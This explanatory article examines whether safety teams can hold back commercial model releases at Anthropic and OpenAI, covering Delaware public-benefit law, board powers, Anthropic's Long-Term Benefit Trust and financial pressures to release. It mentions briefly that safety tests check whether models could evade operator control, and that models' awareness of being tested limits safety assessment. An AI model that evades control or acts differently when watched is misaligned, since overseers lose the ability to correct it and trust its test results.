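# Can safety teams constrain commercial releases at public-benefit AI companies?

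## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and why some companies added safety counterweights

Anthropic and OpenAI, the San Francisco companies best known for the assistants Claude and ChatGPT respectively, build large AI models and sell access to them. Each has a safety team that tests new models for dangerous abilities, designs safeguards against misuse and advises on whether to release a model to customers. Both are also public-benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose founding documents name a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside stockholders' returns. Each has added another body meant to hold the business to a safety mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation at OpenAI. Whether a safety team can hold back a profitable model under these arrangements depends on who decides whether to release it and who can overrule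 or replace that person.

### From training to release

Before a release, engineers train a model on a very large body of text, code and images, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The safety team usually starts testing intermediate versions before training ends. It checks whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade its operators' control. The team compares the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards (Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework). It then reports its findings and recommends a full release, a restricted release or no release.

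The safety team advises, but senior executives, and ultimately the chief executive, decide whether to release a model. They also decide the date, the price, which customers get access and which safeguards ship with the model. The board of directors oversees the executives. It rarely votes on individual products, but it can demand reports, order the executives to wait, or replace them. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members at the time of the company's public filing in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees OpenAI's safety decisions and can halt a release.

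Safety tests often don't settle whether a model should be released. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company also conceded new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. So a safety team will often bring executives a doubt rather than proof of danger. One executive may take "we could not rule this out" as a reason to wait, and another as a reason to release with closer monitoring, so the decision depends on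 who has authority over the release.

People who talk about a safety team's influence often conflate several different powers. The power to advise lets the team give evidence and a recommendation to the decision-maker, who can disregard both. The power to delay lets it hold a release back for a time. A safety team may have some of this power without anyone having granted it, because the company's procedure requires a test report and the report is unfinished. Executives can end such a delay by shortening the tests or assigning more staff. A veto lets its holder stop a release against the executives' wishes for as long as the objection stands.

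The last power is to dismiss the person who decides. Dismissal may not prevent a release, since a new chief executive may release the same model a month later, but the threat of it can influence a decision that nobody formally overrules. Safety staff can normally advise and have some informal power to delay, while the board has the legal power to veto and to dismiss. Anthropic's Trust has less direct power than the board. In late 2023, a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", nor any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus, under which the Trust elects and removes directors, and only the directors could then change the chief executive.

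### Stockholders, directors and the charter

These powers follow from ordinary company law. Stockholders own a corporation, but they have no right to run it or choose its products. A share gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value and usually a vote. Stockholders influence the company mainly by electing directors.

The board of directors has legal authority over the company's affairs. It appoints the chief executive and delegates daily decisions to that person, but it can revoke that authority. A chief executive who releases a model is using authority delegated by the board, and a safety researcher has only as much of it as the chief executive delegates in turn.

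Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally for someone else's benefit. In a conventional corporation in Delaware, where many large American companies register, they owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. They can turn down a profitable product to protect the public, but they would want to explain how the decision served stockholders in the long run.

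A corporation's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, is the document that legally creates it. It sets out the company's purpose, the classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Changing it normally takes a board resolution and a stockholder vote, whereas a company can rewrite a safety framework by internal decision. A safeguard in the charter is therefore harder to drop than one in a safety framework.

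The charter of a public benefit corporation must name a public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. After weighing these interests, they can release a lucrative model, or hold it back and openly give the public benefit as their reason. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as "legal latitude" for the board to consider wider consequences when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a particular system. The latitude belongs to the directors, and it doesn't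 give a vote to a safety researcher who thinks they have struck the balance badly.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also explains to small investors that owning a company does not always mean controlling it. Public holders of Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote on general stockholder matters. A single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries the other 50.1%, and the Trust separately elects a majority of the directors. Outside investors who wanted faster releases could not vote the board out, but they could still put pressure on managers, who watch the share price, by selling their shares.

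### How the counterweights came about

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders to owe a return. Training larger models soon required more money than donations would cover. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, whose investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, at first 100 times. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board, whose directors had a duty to the mission, kept control of the subsidiary as an early attempt at a counterweight to its investors.

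According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), Dario Amodei, a vice president of research at OpenAI, left the following year with six colleagues over disagreements about safety, and they founded Anthropic as a public-benefit corporation in February 2021. This explanation for their departure comes largely from the founders, who told Vox for *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* that their aim was a new company that put safety first from its founding. OpenAI would not comment on their account.

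Anthropic's founders wanted outside capital from the start, so they chose to form a PBC, which has stockholders and a stated public purpose. They then judged that PBC status alone was too weak for the decisions they expected to face, and added the Trust. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, saying, "They don't want their company to fall apart." That concern may explain why the Trust acts slowly, by electing directors, and has no direct control over releases or the chief executive. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later adopted a similar structure. Its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days, and in 2025 the company became a PBC whose directors the Foundation appoints.

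### What a delay costs

Far more money is at stake in these bodies' decisions now than when they were designed. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, and $33.24 billion over the first nine months, according to The Tech Portal. The reporter Andrew Moran gives $2.5 billion for the same nine months of 2025. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to about $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, while OpenAI's was reportedly $10.9 billion, a figure from The Information cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

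Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The Tech Portal reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Safety staff presumably own shares as their colleagues do, which would give them a financial stake in the releases they advise on.

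OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing but has not gone public. Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that the company would not list that year, and that safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that 2027 had been the likely date for months, and that earlier explanations for the delay concerned valuation and readiness. The safety explanation may still be sincere, but the timetable is not evidence for it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

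Anthropic's commitments to suppliers put more direct pressure on release dates. By November it had agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The obligations run through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report. Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much computing it uses. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, the total was at least $518 billion, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. For instance, if Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference.

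Anthropic's income is much less certain. Customers pay largely by how much they use, and the company told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue. Wang and Soni reported that it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. When the company postpones a model, it still earns money from older ones, but it loses the growth the new model would have brought, and customers may move to a competitor in the meantime. Its computing bills stay the same because it ordered the capacity long before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the lead time at 12 to 18 months.

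The $69.8 billion due within a year comes to about $1.3 billion a week, roughly equal to Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter. If revenue stopped growing, those payments would absorb all of it, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, roughly one and a half times the third-quarter pace of revenue. Anthropic may cover some lease payments by issuing the chipmaker Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, and UA.News reports that it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would add nearly $1.7 billion a year in interest.

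OpenAI is in a tighter financial position. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, it has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, about fifteen times its annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November. That revenue was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter and roughly unchanged from two months earlier. Sales had surged after GPT-6 launched in September, but people familiar with the matter largely blamed the later shortfall on the weak debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The episode shows how closely income follows releases, but it is poor support for rushing them, because sales stalled even though OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

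Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would run out of money if it delayed a release by a few weeks. If Anthropic's revenue had stayed flat in the third quarter, it would have taken in about $5.4 billion less, around 4% of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the same date. Competition is probably the stronger pressure in the short run. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to pace its development of AI, and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company will not slow down unless its rivals do too. Anthropic did warn investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that reduced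 near-term stockholder value. This warning protects the company if stockholders later complain about a delay, but it doesn't limit executives' freedom to release models.

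## What public-benefit law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company both operate under Delaware's 2013 law on public benefit corporations (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368). Ordinary corporate law covers whatever those sections leave out. The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but gives outsiders very little power to make them do so.

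### What directors have to weigh

Section 362 broadly defines the public benefit that a PBC's charter must name. It covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such, including artistic, religious and technological effects. Each company chooses its own wording and can later change it. In its 2021 charter, Anthropic promised to develop AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic refers instead to humanity's long-term benefit. Both versions commit the company to developing advanced AI and doing so responsibly, so directors can cite the stated benefit whether they release a model or hold one back.

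Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people affected and the stated benefit. It doesn't rank these or set a minimum weight for any of them. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh other groups' interests only as far as this helps stockholders financially. A conventional board could postpone a dangerous model because a disaster would ruin the company, while a PBC's board could postpone it to protect people even if the company would survive.

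In return, section 365(b) gives directors strong protection. They owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit or to anyone else the company's conduct affects. If a criminal used a hastily released model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients might sue the company under other laws, but they couldn't sue its directors for striking the balance badly.

The same subsection protects directors against stockholders. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Roughly, directors must look at the relevant evidence before deciding, have no personal conflict of interest, and avoid decisions that no sensible person would approve.

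Section 365(c) makes the second condition easier to meet. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict, unless it would do so in a conventional corporation. A director whose shares may rise after a release can therefore still count as disinterested. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests is not treated as having acted disloyally or in bad faith. This rule applies to the common charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and to the company's power to cover their legal costs. Directors who weigh the interests badly but honestly will therefore seldom have to pay anything themselves.

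Section 366 requires a report to stockholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. It could adopt a standard that no model goes on sale before the safety team finishes its tests, and would then have to report any breach. It could instead count the safety papers its researchers publish, which wouldn't show whether releases were rushed. Either approach appears to satisfy the statute. The law doesn't require yearly reports, publication or an outside certifier, though a company's charter or bylaws can. Experts likewise told the Associated Press, in a story that Boston 25 News carried, that Anthropic had wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society.

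### Becoming a PBC, and ceasing to be one

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for a company to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) or stop being one. The headings in Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) show that section 363 then covered "votes required" and "appraisal rights". Converting in either direction required the approval of two-thirds of the company's voting stock. Appraisal rights let stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC make the company buy their shares at fair value. The 2020 act removed both rules and left section 363 with only a restriction on mergers with nonprofits. By default, the board now proposes the amendment and a majority of the voting stock must approve it, as with most charter changes.

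The change helped companies that wanted to take on a public purpose. The software company Veeva Systems, which went public as a conventional corporation in 2013, converted to a PBC in 2021. But the change also made PBC status a less reliable commitment. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, two law professors, question what value the statute provides, especially in a listed company, now that stockholders are freer to abandon that status. At Anthropic, the co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote would be enough to approve an exit under the default rule, if the board proposed one and the charter set no further condition.

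Elon Musk's AI company xAI did give up its benefit-corporation status, though under Nevada law. Musk had incorporated it in 2023 as a benefit corporation, an older form related to Delaware's public-benefit corporation. Brakman Reiser notes in *A Tall Order* (2026) that benefit corporations must aim at a "general public benefit", whereas a Delaware company picks a specific one. xAI's stated purpose was a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware law, which requires a statement to stockholders every two years.

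xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to a CNBC report on state records, which MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relayed. At the time, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. Hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with public-benefit status. Even Musk's lawyer described it that way in a May 2025 court filing against OpenAI, according to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion. The same summary notes that xAI never published the impact reports expected of such a company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that uncovered the filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity.

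The records don't show why xAI gave up its public-benefit status, so the accusation about its motives remains unproven. They show that a private company can drop its public purpose without telling the public. Anthropic could not do this as quietly now, because a listed company must publish a proposed charter amendment before its stockholders vote on it, but publication would not stop the founders from approving the change.

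### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million on the day the plaintiffs file. Before 2020, the section covered only derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. It now covers every kind of action to enforce the duty.

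Customers and the general public cannot sue under these rules. Safety researchers who believe their employer has released a dangerous model cannot sue either, unless they own enough stock. The subchapter also gives regulators no enforcement role, although the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained separate commitments from OpenAI when it restructured.

Anthropic's listing made it far cheaper to qualify. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) put the number of shares outstanding after the offering at about 13.2 billion, so 2% of the company is about 264 million shares, worth roughly $21.9 billion. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* gave a higher value for the company, 2% of which would be $30 billion, but that valuation includes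 employees' options and unissued shares, and the statute counts only outstanding shares.

The 2% route therefore requires about 11,000 times as much stock as the $2 million route. Almost any large pension fund could meet the $2 million threshold, as could a thousand small investors with $2,000 of stock each. So could an Anthropic employee with 24,100 shares, although options and unvested stock would not count. The number of shares needed depends on their price, so at $50 a share, plaintiffs would need 40,000. In a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, plaintiffs must generally also have owned stock when the events took place, so an investor who objects to a release cannot buy shares afterwards to bring one.

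OpenAI is still private, so only the 2% test applies. Because the company is so large, few investors besides the biggest could meet it, and those investors have the most to gain from a profitable release.

### Why standing does not win the case

The leading case on these duties is *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), which concerned a lender to international students. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, decided it on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes it as the first ruling to address the fiduciary duties of directors of public-benefit corporations.

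The lender, MPower Financing, ran short of cash in early 2025 and risked breaching the terms of its debt. Two investment firms that already held about a quarter of its stock offered new money. In return, they would convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares, at a proposed price that began at $2.04 a share and ended at $2.25. MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had valued its shares at $15.50. The deal would raise the two firms' stake to nearly 85% and shrink everyone else's. The board gave the decision to three independent directors, who hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser. Holders of more than half the stock objected in writing and asked for a vote. The company never held one, and the three directors approved the deal.

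Stockholders with nearly 30% of the company, about fifteen times the holding that section 367 requires, then sued and lost before trial. They conceded that the three directors were independent and challenged only the search for a better offer, which concerned stockholders' money. They did not challenge how the directors had balanced the other interests (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Cook ruled that section 365(b) protected the decision. He read its "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as excluding only corporate waste, which in essence means giving away the company's assets for almost nothing.

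Greco and Guarnera conclude that section 365(b) works as a statutory version of the business judgement rule, under which courts rarely second-guess informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Simmerman and her co-authors also expect PBC boards to enjoy "significant protection and flexibility". Both sets of lawyers have an interest in reassuring boards because their firms advise companies, and Simmerman's firm, Wilson Sonsini, represented Anthropic in its listing. However, the text of the statute supports their reading.

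The ruling is a limited guide to AI releases. It comes from a trial court, and the plaintiffs complained about their own financial losses, whereas someone challenging a hasty release would claim that the board had neglected the public. Cook also left open a stricter test, under which a court would ask whether a PBC's board had balanced the interests reasonably. But he raised it for sales of control, so it would probably not help someone challenging a product release.

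The case also shows how slow a lawsuit can be. The stockholders sued on 6 August 2025, the court refused two weeks later to speed up the case, and Cook dismissed it almost a year after it began. The stockholders had asked for an injunction, a court order that could have restrained the company, but dropped that request during oral argument. AI companies release new models within weeks or months of each other, so a suit over a model at this pace would end long after customers had started using it, and perhaps after the company had replaced it.

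### Two decisions under the statute

Suppose Anthropic's safety team cannot rule out that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, so the board postpones the release for three months. The company loses revenue, its share price falls, and an investor with $2 million of stock sues. The investor would almost certainly lose, because the directors can show that they read the safety report and a forecast of the lost sales and that none of them gained personally from the delay, and because a sensible person could easily approve of waiting.

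A conventional board would probably win this case too, under the ordinary business judgement rule. For a routine delay, PBC status adds little except that directors are free to cite public safety as their reason.

The form matters more when someone tries to buy the company. Once directors of a conventional Delaware corporation decide to sell control, they must seek the best price reasonably available. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Cook held that this price-only duty doesn't apply to PBC directors. Anthropic's board could therefore reject the highest bidder for planning to close the safety team.

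Now suppose the board has the same doubt about the biological risk but wants to sell the model before a competitor does. The directors hear the safety team's objection, note that a competitor's model has similar abilities, add some monitoring and approve the release. Their decision is informed, owning company stock does not by itself give them a conflict of interest, and many sensible people would accept their reasons. The statute therefore protects the release, just as it protected the delay. If the model later caused a disaster, the victims could not enforce the balancing duty against the directors, and a stockholder would still have to overcome section 365(b).

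A challenge to a release would have a better chance if executives had hidden the safety team's report from the board, because the directors would not have been informed. A director with a large private stake in a supplier that profits from the release might have a conflict of interest. The third condition might not be met if the board released a model without safeguards after the company's own tests showed that it reliably guided amateurs through making a weapon. Safety teams more often report an unresolved doubt, and a board can usually find a defensible reason to release the model despite it.

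The protection is less certain when the board has not considered a release. Executives normally decide on releases without a board vote, and section 365(b) protects a director's "decision". If the board made no decision, a stockholder could argue that the directors had failed to supervise the executives. Such claims are hard to win in Delaware because the plaintiff generally has to show bad faith. The plaintiff would also need internal evidence. The law firm Akerman notes that Cook repeatedly stressed the MPower investors' failure to obtain the company's books and records before suing. In a case about an AI release, those records would include test reports, board papers and the safety team's written objections.

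### Does the form change what companies do?

Research on PBCs has mostly examined their investors and legal rules, and offers little direct evidence about decisions like these. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) studied the venture capital that PBCs attract. It found that PBCs are gaining acceptance as investments that can earn an adequate return, but argued that PBC status may be a secondary factor in investors' decisions. This suggests that investors don't expect the public benefit to cost them much. They might be right because the law is weak or because the companies' purposes rarely conflict with profit, and the study does not settle which.

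Dorff and his co-authors expected investment in PBCs to stay concentrated in small, new firms in the medium term. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that, at the time of the MPower ruling, had gone public or planned to soon. Most are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. They include Veeva, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. An insurer or eyewear company can often serve the public and its stockholders with the same product, so these companies offer little evidence of how a board would act if it had to give up billions of dollars to avoid an uncertain catastrophe.

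*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, an empirical study of the listed companies, concludes that the statute's default rules have significant limitations that undermine its value as a commitment. Some critics go further and regard the form as a thin disguise for ordinary profit-seeking. They argue that it gives directors legal cover, because they can cite the public benefit when it suits them and ignore it at little risk when it doesn't. Three facts support this view. Directors owe no duty to the public, companies choose their own measures of success, and xAI quietly gave up its public-benefit status.

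Defenders of the public-benefit form think it affects decisions before anyone goes to court. According to *A Strong First Step* (2026), a law review essay, boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all of a decision's costs and benefits, as well as its effect on profit. But a board that was careless about the public could follow the same steps. The duty may still affect what information reaches the board. After the MPower ruling, Greco and Guarnera advised PBC boards to inform themselves about all three interests and record this in their minutes, and Akerman gave similar advice.

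An AI company following that advice would show directors the safety team's findings before an important release. Directors who refused to look at them would risk losing the protection for informed decisions. The safety team would be heard, and the release might be delayed briefly while the board read its report, but the directors could then approve the release over the team's objection and remain protected.

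For release decisions, the evidence so far fits the legal-cover view better. No court has yet ruled on a PBC board that knowingly chose profit over its stated benefit, and the studies do not show how often boards choose the benefit over profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Gadinis thought going public might help, because investors would ask Anthropic more questions and the company would have to answer some of them. Those questions could reveal a rushed safety review, though many investors would also want to know when the next model was coming.

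## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the limits of its power over the board

Delaware law lets directors decide how much weight to give safety, so the people who choose the directors have more influence over a release than anyone who might sue over it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a handful of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, has much of the power to choose directors. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a majority of the board. The Trust's directors first formed a majority in April 2026, well over a year after the charter allowed it, and lost it the next month. Since the listing, the Trust apparently needs the agreement of a committee that the founders will probably control to fill its fourth seat on a seven-member board.

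### The design of 2023

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. It wanted directors to have the right incentives "at key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. Releasing a model that might help someone make a weapon would be one such juncture. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who designed the Trust, describes it as a way to "fine-tune" the ordinary public-benefit corporation.

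Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust. The trustees of an ordinary trust look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a goal, in this case Anthropic's mission, and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to the goal. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website about AI companies' safety practices, quotes the Trust's designers as saying that the trust agreement gives that right to the company and to stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough.

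The Trust owns Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect directors. The Trust is designed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Executives and investors therefore can't vote a trustee out, at least under the rules Anthropic has described. No one outside the Trust can require a new trustee to know much about AI, either.

In late 2023, the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman's reading of the charter he obtained from Delaware in June 2024, dates their second seat to July 2024 and their third, which made a majority, to that November. In the comments, a reader quoted the condition for the third seat, which would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The board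 must therefore have made that determination around March 2024. On paper, at least, rapid fundraising brought the Trust's majority forward by two and a half years.

### The override, from one charter to the next

The designers also let stockholders change the Trust or remove its powers without the trustees' consent, calling this "a kind of failsafe" against them. In 2023 Anthropic said only that such changes would require "sufficiently large supermajorities", and that the required size would rise as the Trust gained board seats.

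Under the 2024 charter, stockholders could amend the provisions on the Trust in two ways. The first required separate approval from the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock, and the holders of other voting preferred stock. (Preferred stock is the kind venture investors usually buy. Anthropic raised its first large round in 2021, from investors who included Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of AI-safety work.) Until November 2025, a simple majority of each group was enough. After that, the charter required 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The second way was a single stockholder vote that excluded the Trust's own shares and required 75% approval at first and 85% from November 2025.

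Any such amendment also needed the support of at least 75% of the board, which gave the Trust a second protection. On a board of five, four directors would have had to approve it, including at least two of the three elected by the Trust, who would have been voting against the Trust's interests. On a board of seven, six would have had to approve it, including at least three of the Trust's four. AI Lab Watch concluded that this would give the Trust "tons of independence" from charter amendments once it had elected its majority. The protection was much weaker while the Trust left its seats empty.

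Two years later, the override seemed to be gone from the charter, which Anthropic amended in September 2026, shortly before going public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no provision that let other stockholders overrule the Trust. The amended charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

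This may not have been a real change. In 2024 Stein-Perlman noticed a clause under which Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and another that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the Trust while the stock existed. He couldn't reconcile these clauses with the amendment thresholds and suspected that he had misread something. Either Anthropic removed the stockholders' route between 2024 and 2026, or Stein-Perlman and loops gave different weight to similar clauses. Stein-Perlman said he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole, and loops, who writes under a pseudonym, claims no legal expertise.

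The September charter no longer contained an older restriction on board decisions. According to loops, earlier charters required approval of certain matters by either 61% of the directors or the director whom the preferred stockholders elected. The Trust's majority would have fallen one vote short of 61%, with three of five directors (60%) or four of seven (57%). A secret agreement listed those matters, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they included product releases.

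### How slowly the Trust filled its seats

The charters allowed the Trust to elect directors but did not require it to, and the trustees were slow to act. Anthropic had planned for them to choose their first director in autumn 2023, but it did not announce that director, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. That June, a month before the Trust was due its second seat, Stein-Perlman complained that the Trust hadn't filled a board seat left by a departing director. Two of the five trustees had also left and not been replaced.

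In May 2025, Advanced Television reported that Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings had become the next director (*Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). By then the Trust had been entitled to a board majority for six months. Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan followed, and the board grew to seven seats, of which the Trust controlled four. All four were filled by April 2026, which gave the Trust its majority seventeen months later than the charter required.

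Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His departure left three directors elected by the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders chose. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Until the trustees replaced Kreps, Dario Amodei could therefore pass any ordinary motion with the support of his sister and Razavi.

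The seat was still empty on 7 October. Anthropic did much of the work on its listing while the Trust lacked a working majority, including confidentially filing its draft prospectus in June and amending its charter in September. Nothing public suggests that management kept the seat open. The trustees could have filled it, and loops thought they "should really get on" with doing so. If the Trust can go five months without replacing a director during a corporate change as important as a listing, it is unlikely to replace one in the week before a release.

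The trustees picked two founders of technology companies, a drug company's chief executive and a former White House official, none of whom made his career in AI safety. When Hastings joined, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing the social challenges of AI. Narasimhan runs a business that must satisfy regulators about a product's safety before selling it, which may make him more comfortable with delay than most executives. But a safety researcher with an unsettling test result would have to explain it to directors who have mostly judged products as managers.

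### From AI safety specialists to law, security and economics

The trustees have changed in a similar way. Jason Matheny, one of the original five, left in December 2023. He headed RAND, a policy research institute, and had long worked on the risks of new technologies. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, left in April 2024. He was a leading researcher on how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and had founded a research centre on the problem.

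*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes the four people who were trustees by 21 October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine leads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist known for helping discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, had just taken one of two vacant places. Stubbs advises the US government on defence technology and has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI, but his main field is physics.

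Anthropic told investors that it intends the trustees to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The October group covered the last three well. Mowshowitz called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems about right. Bernanke has made decisions with enormous consequences under pressure and with poor data, which is relevant experience for a disputed release. But the group lacks someone who could read a safety team's test report and tell whether the executives' summary of it is fair. It can ask for advice on this, but the people best placed to give it work for Anthropic.

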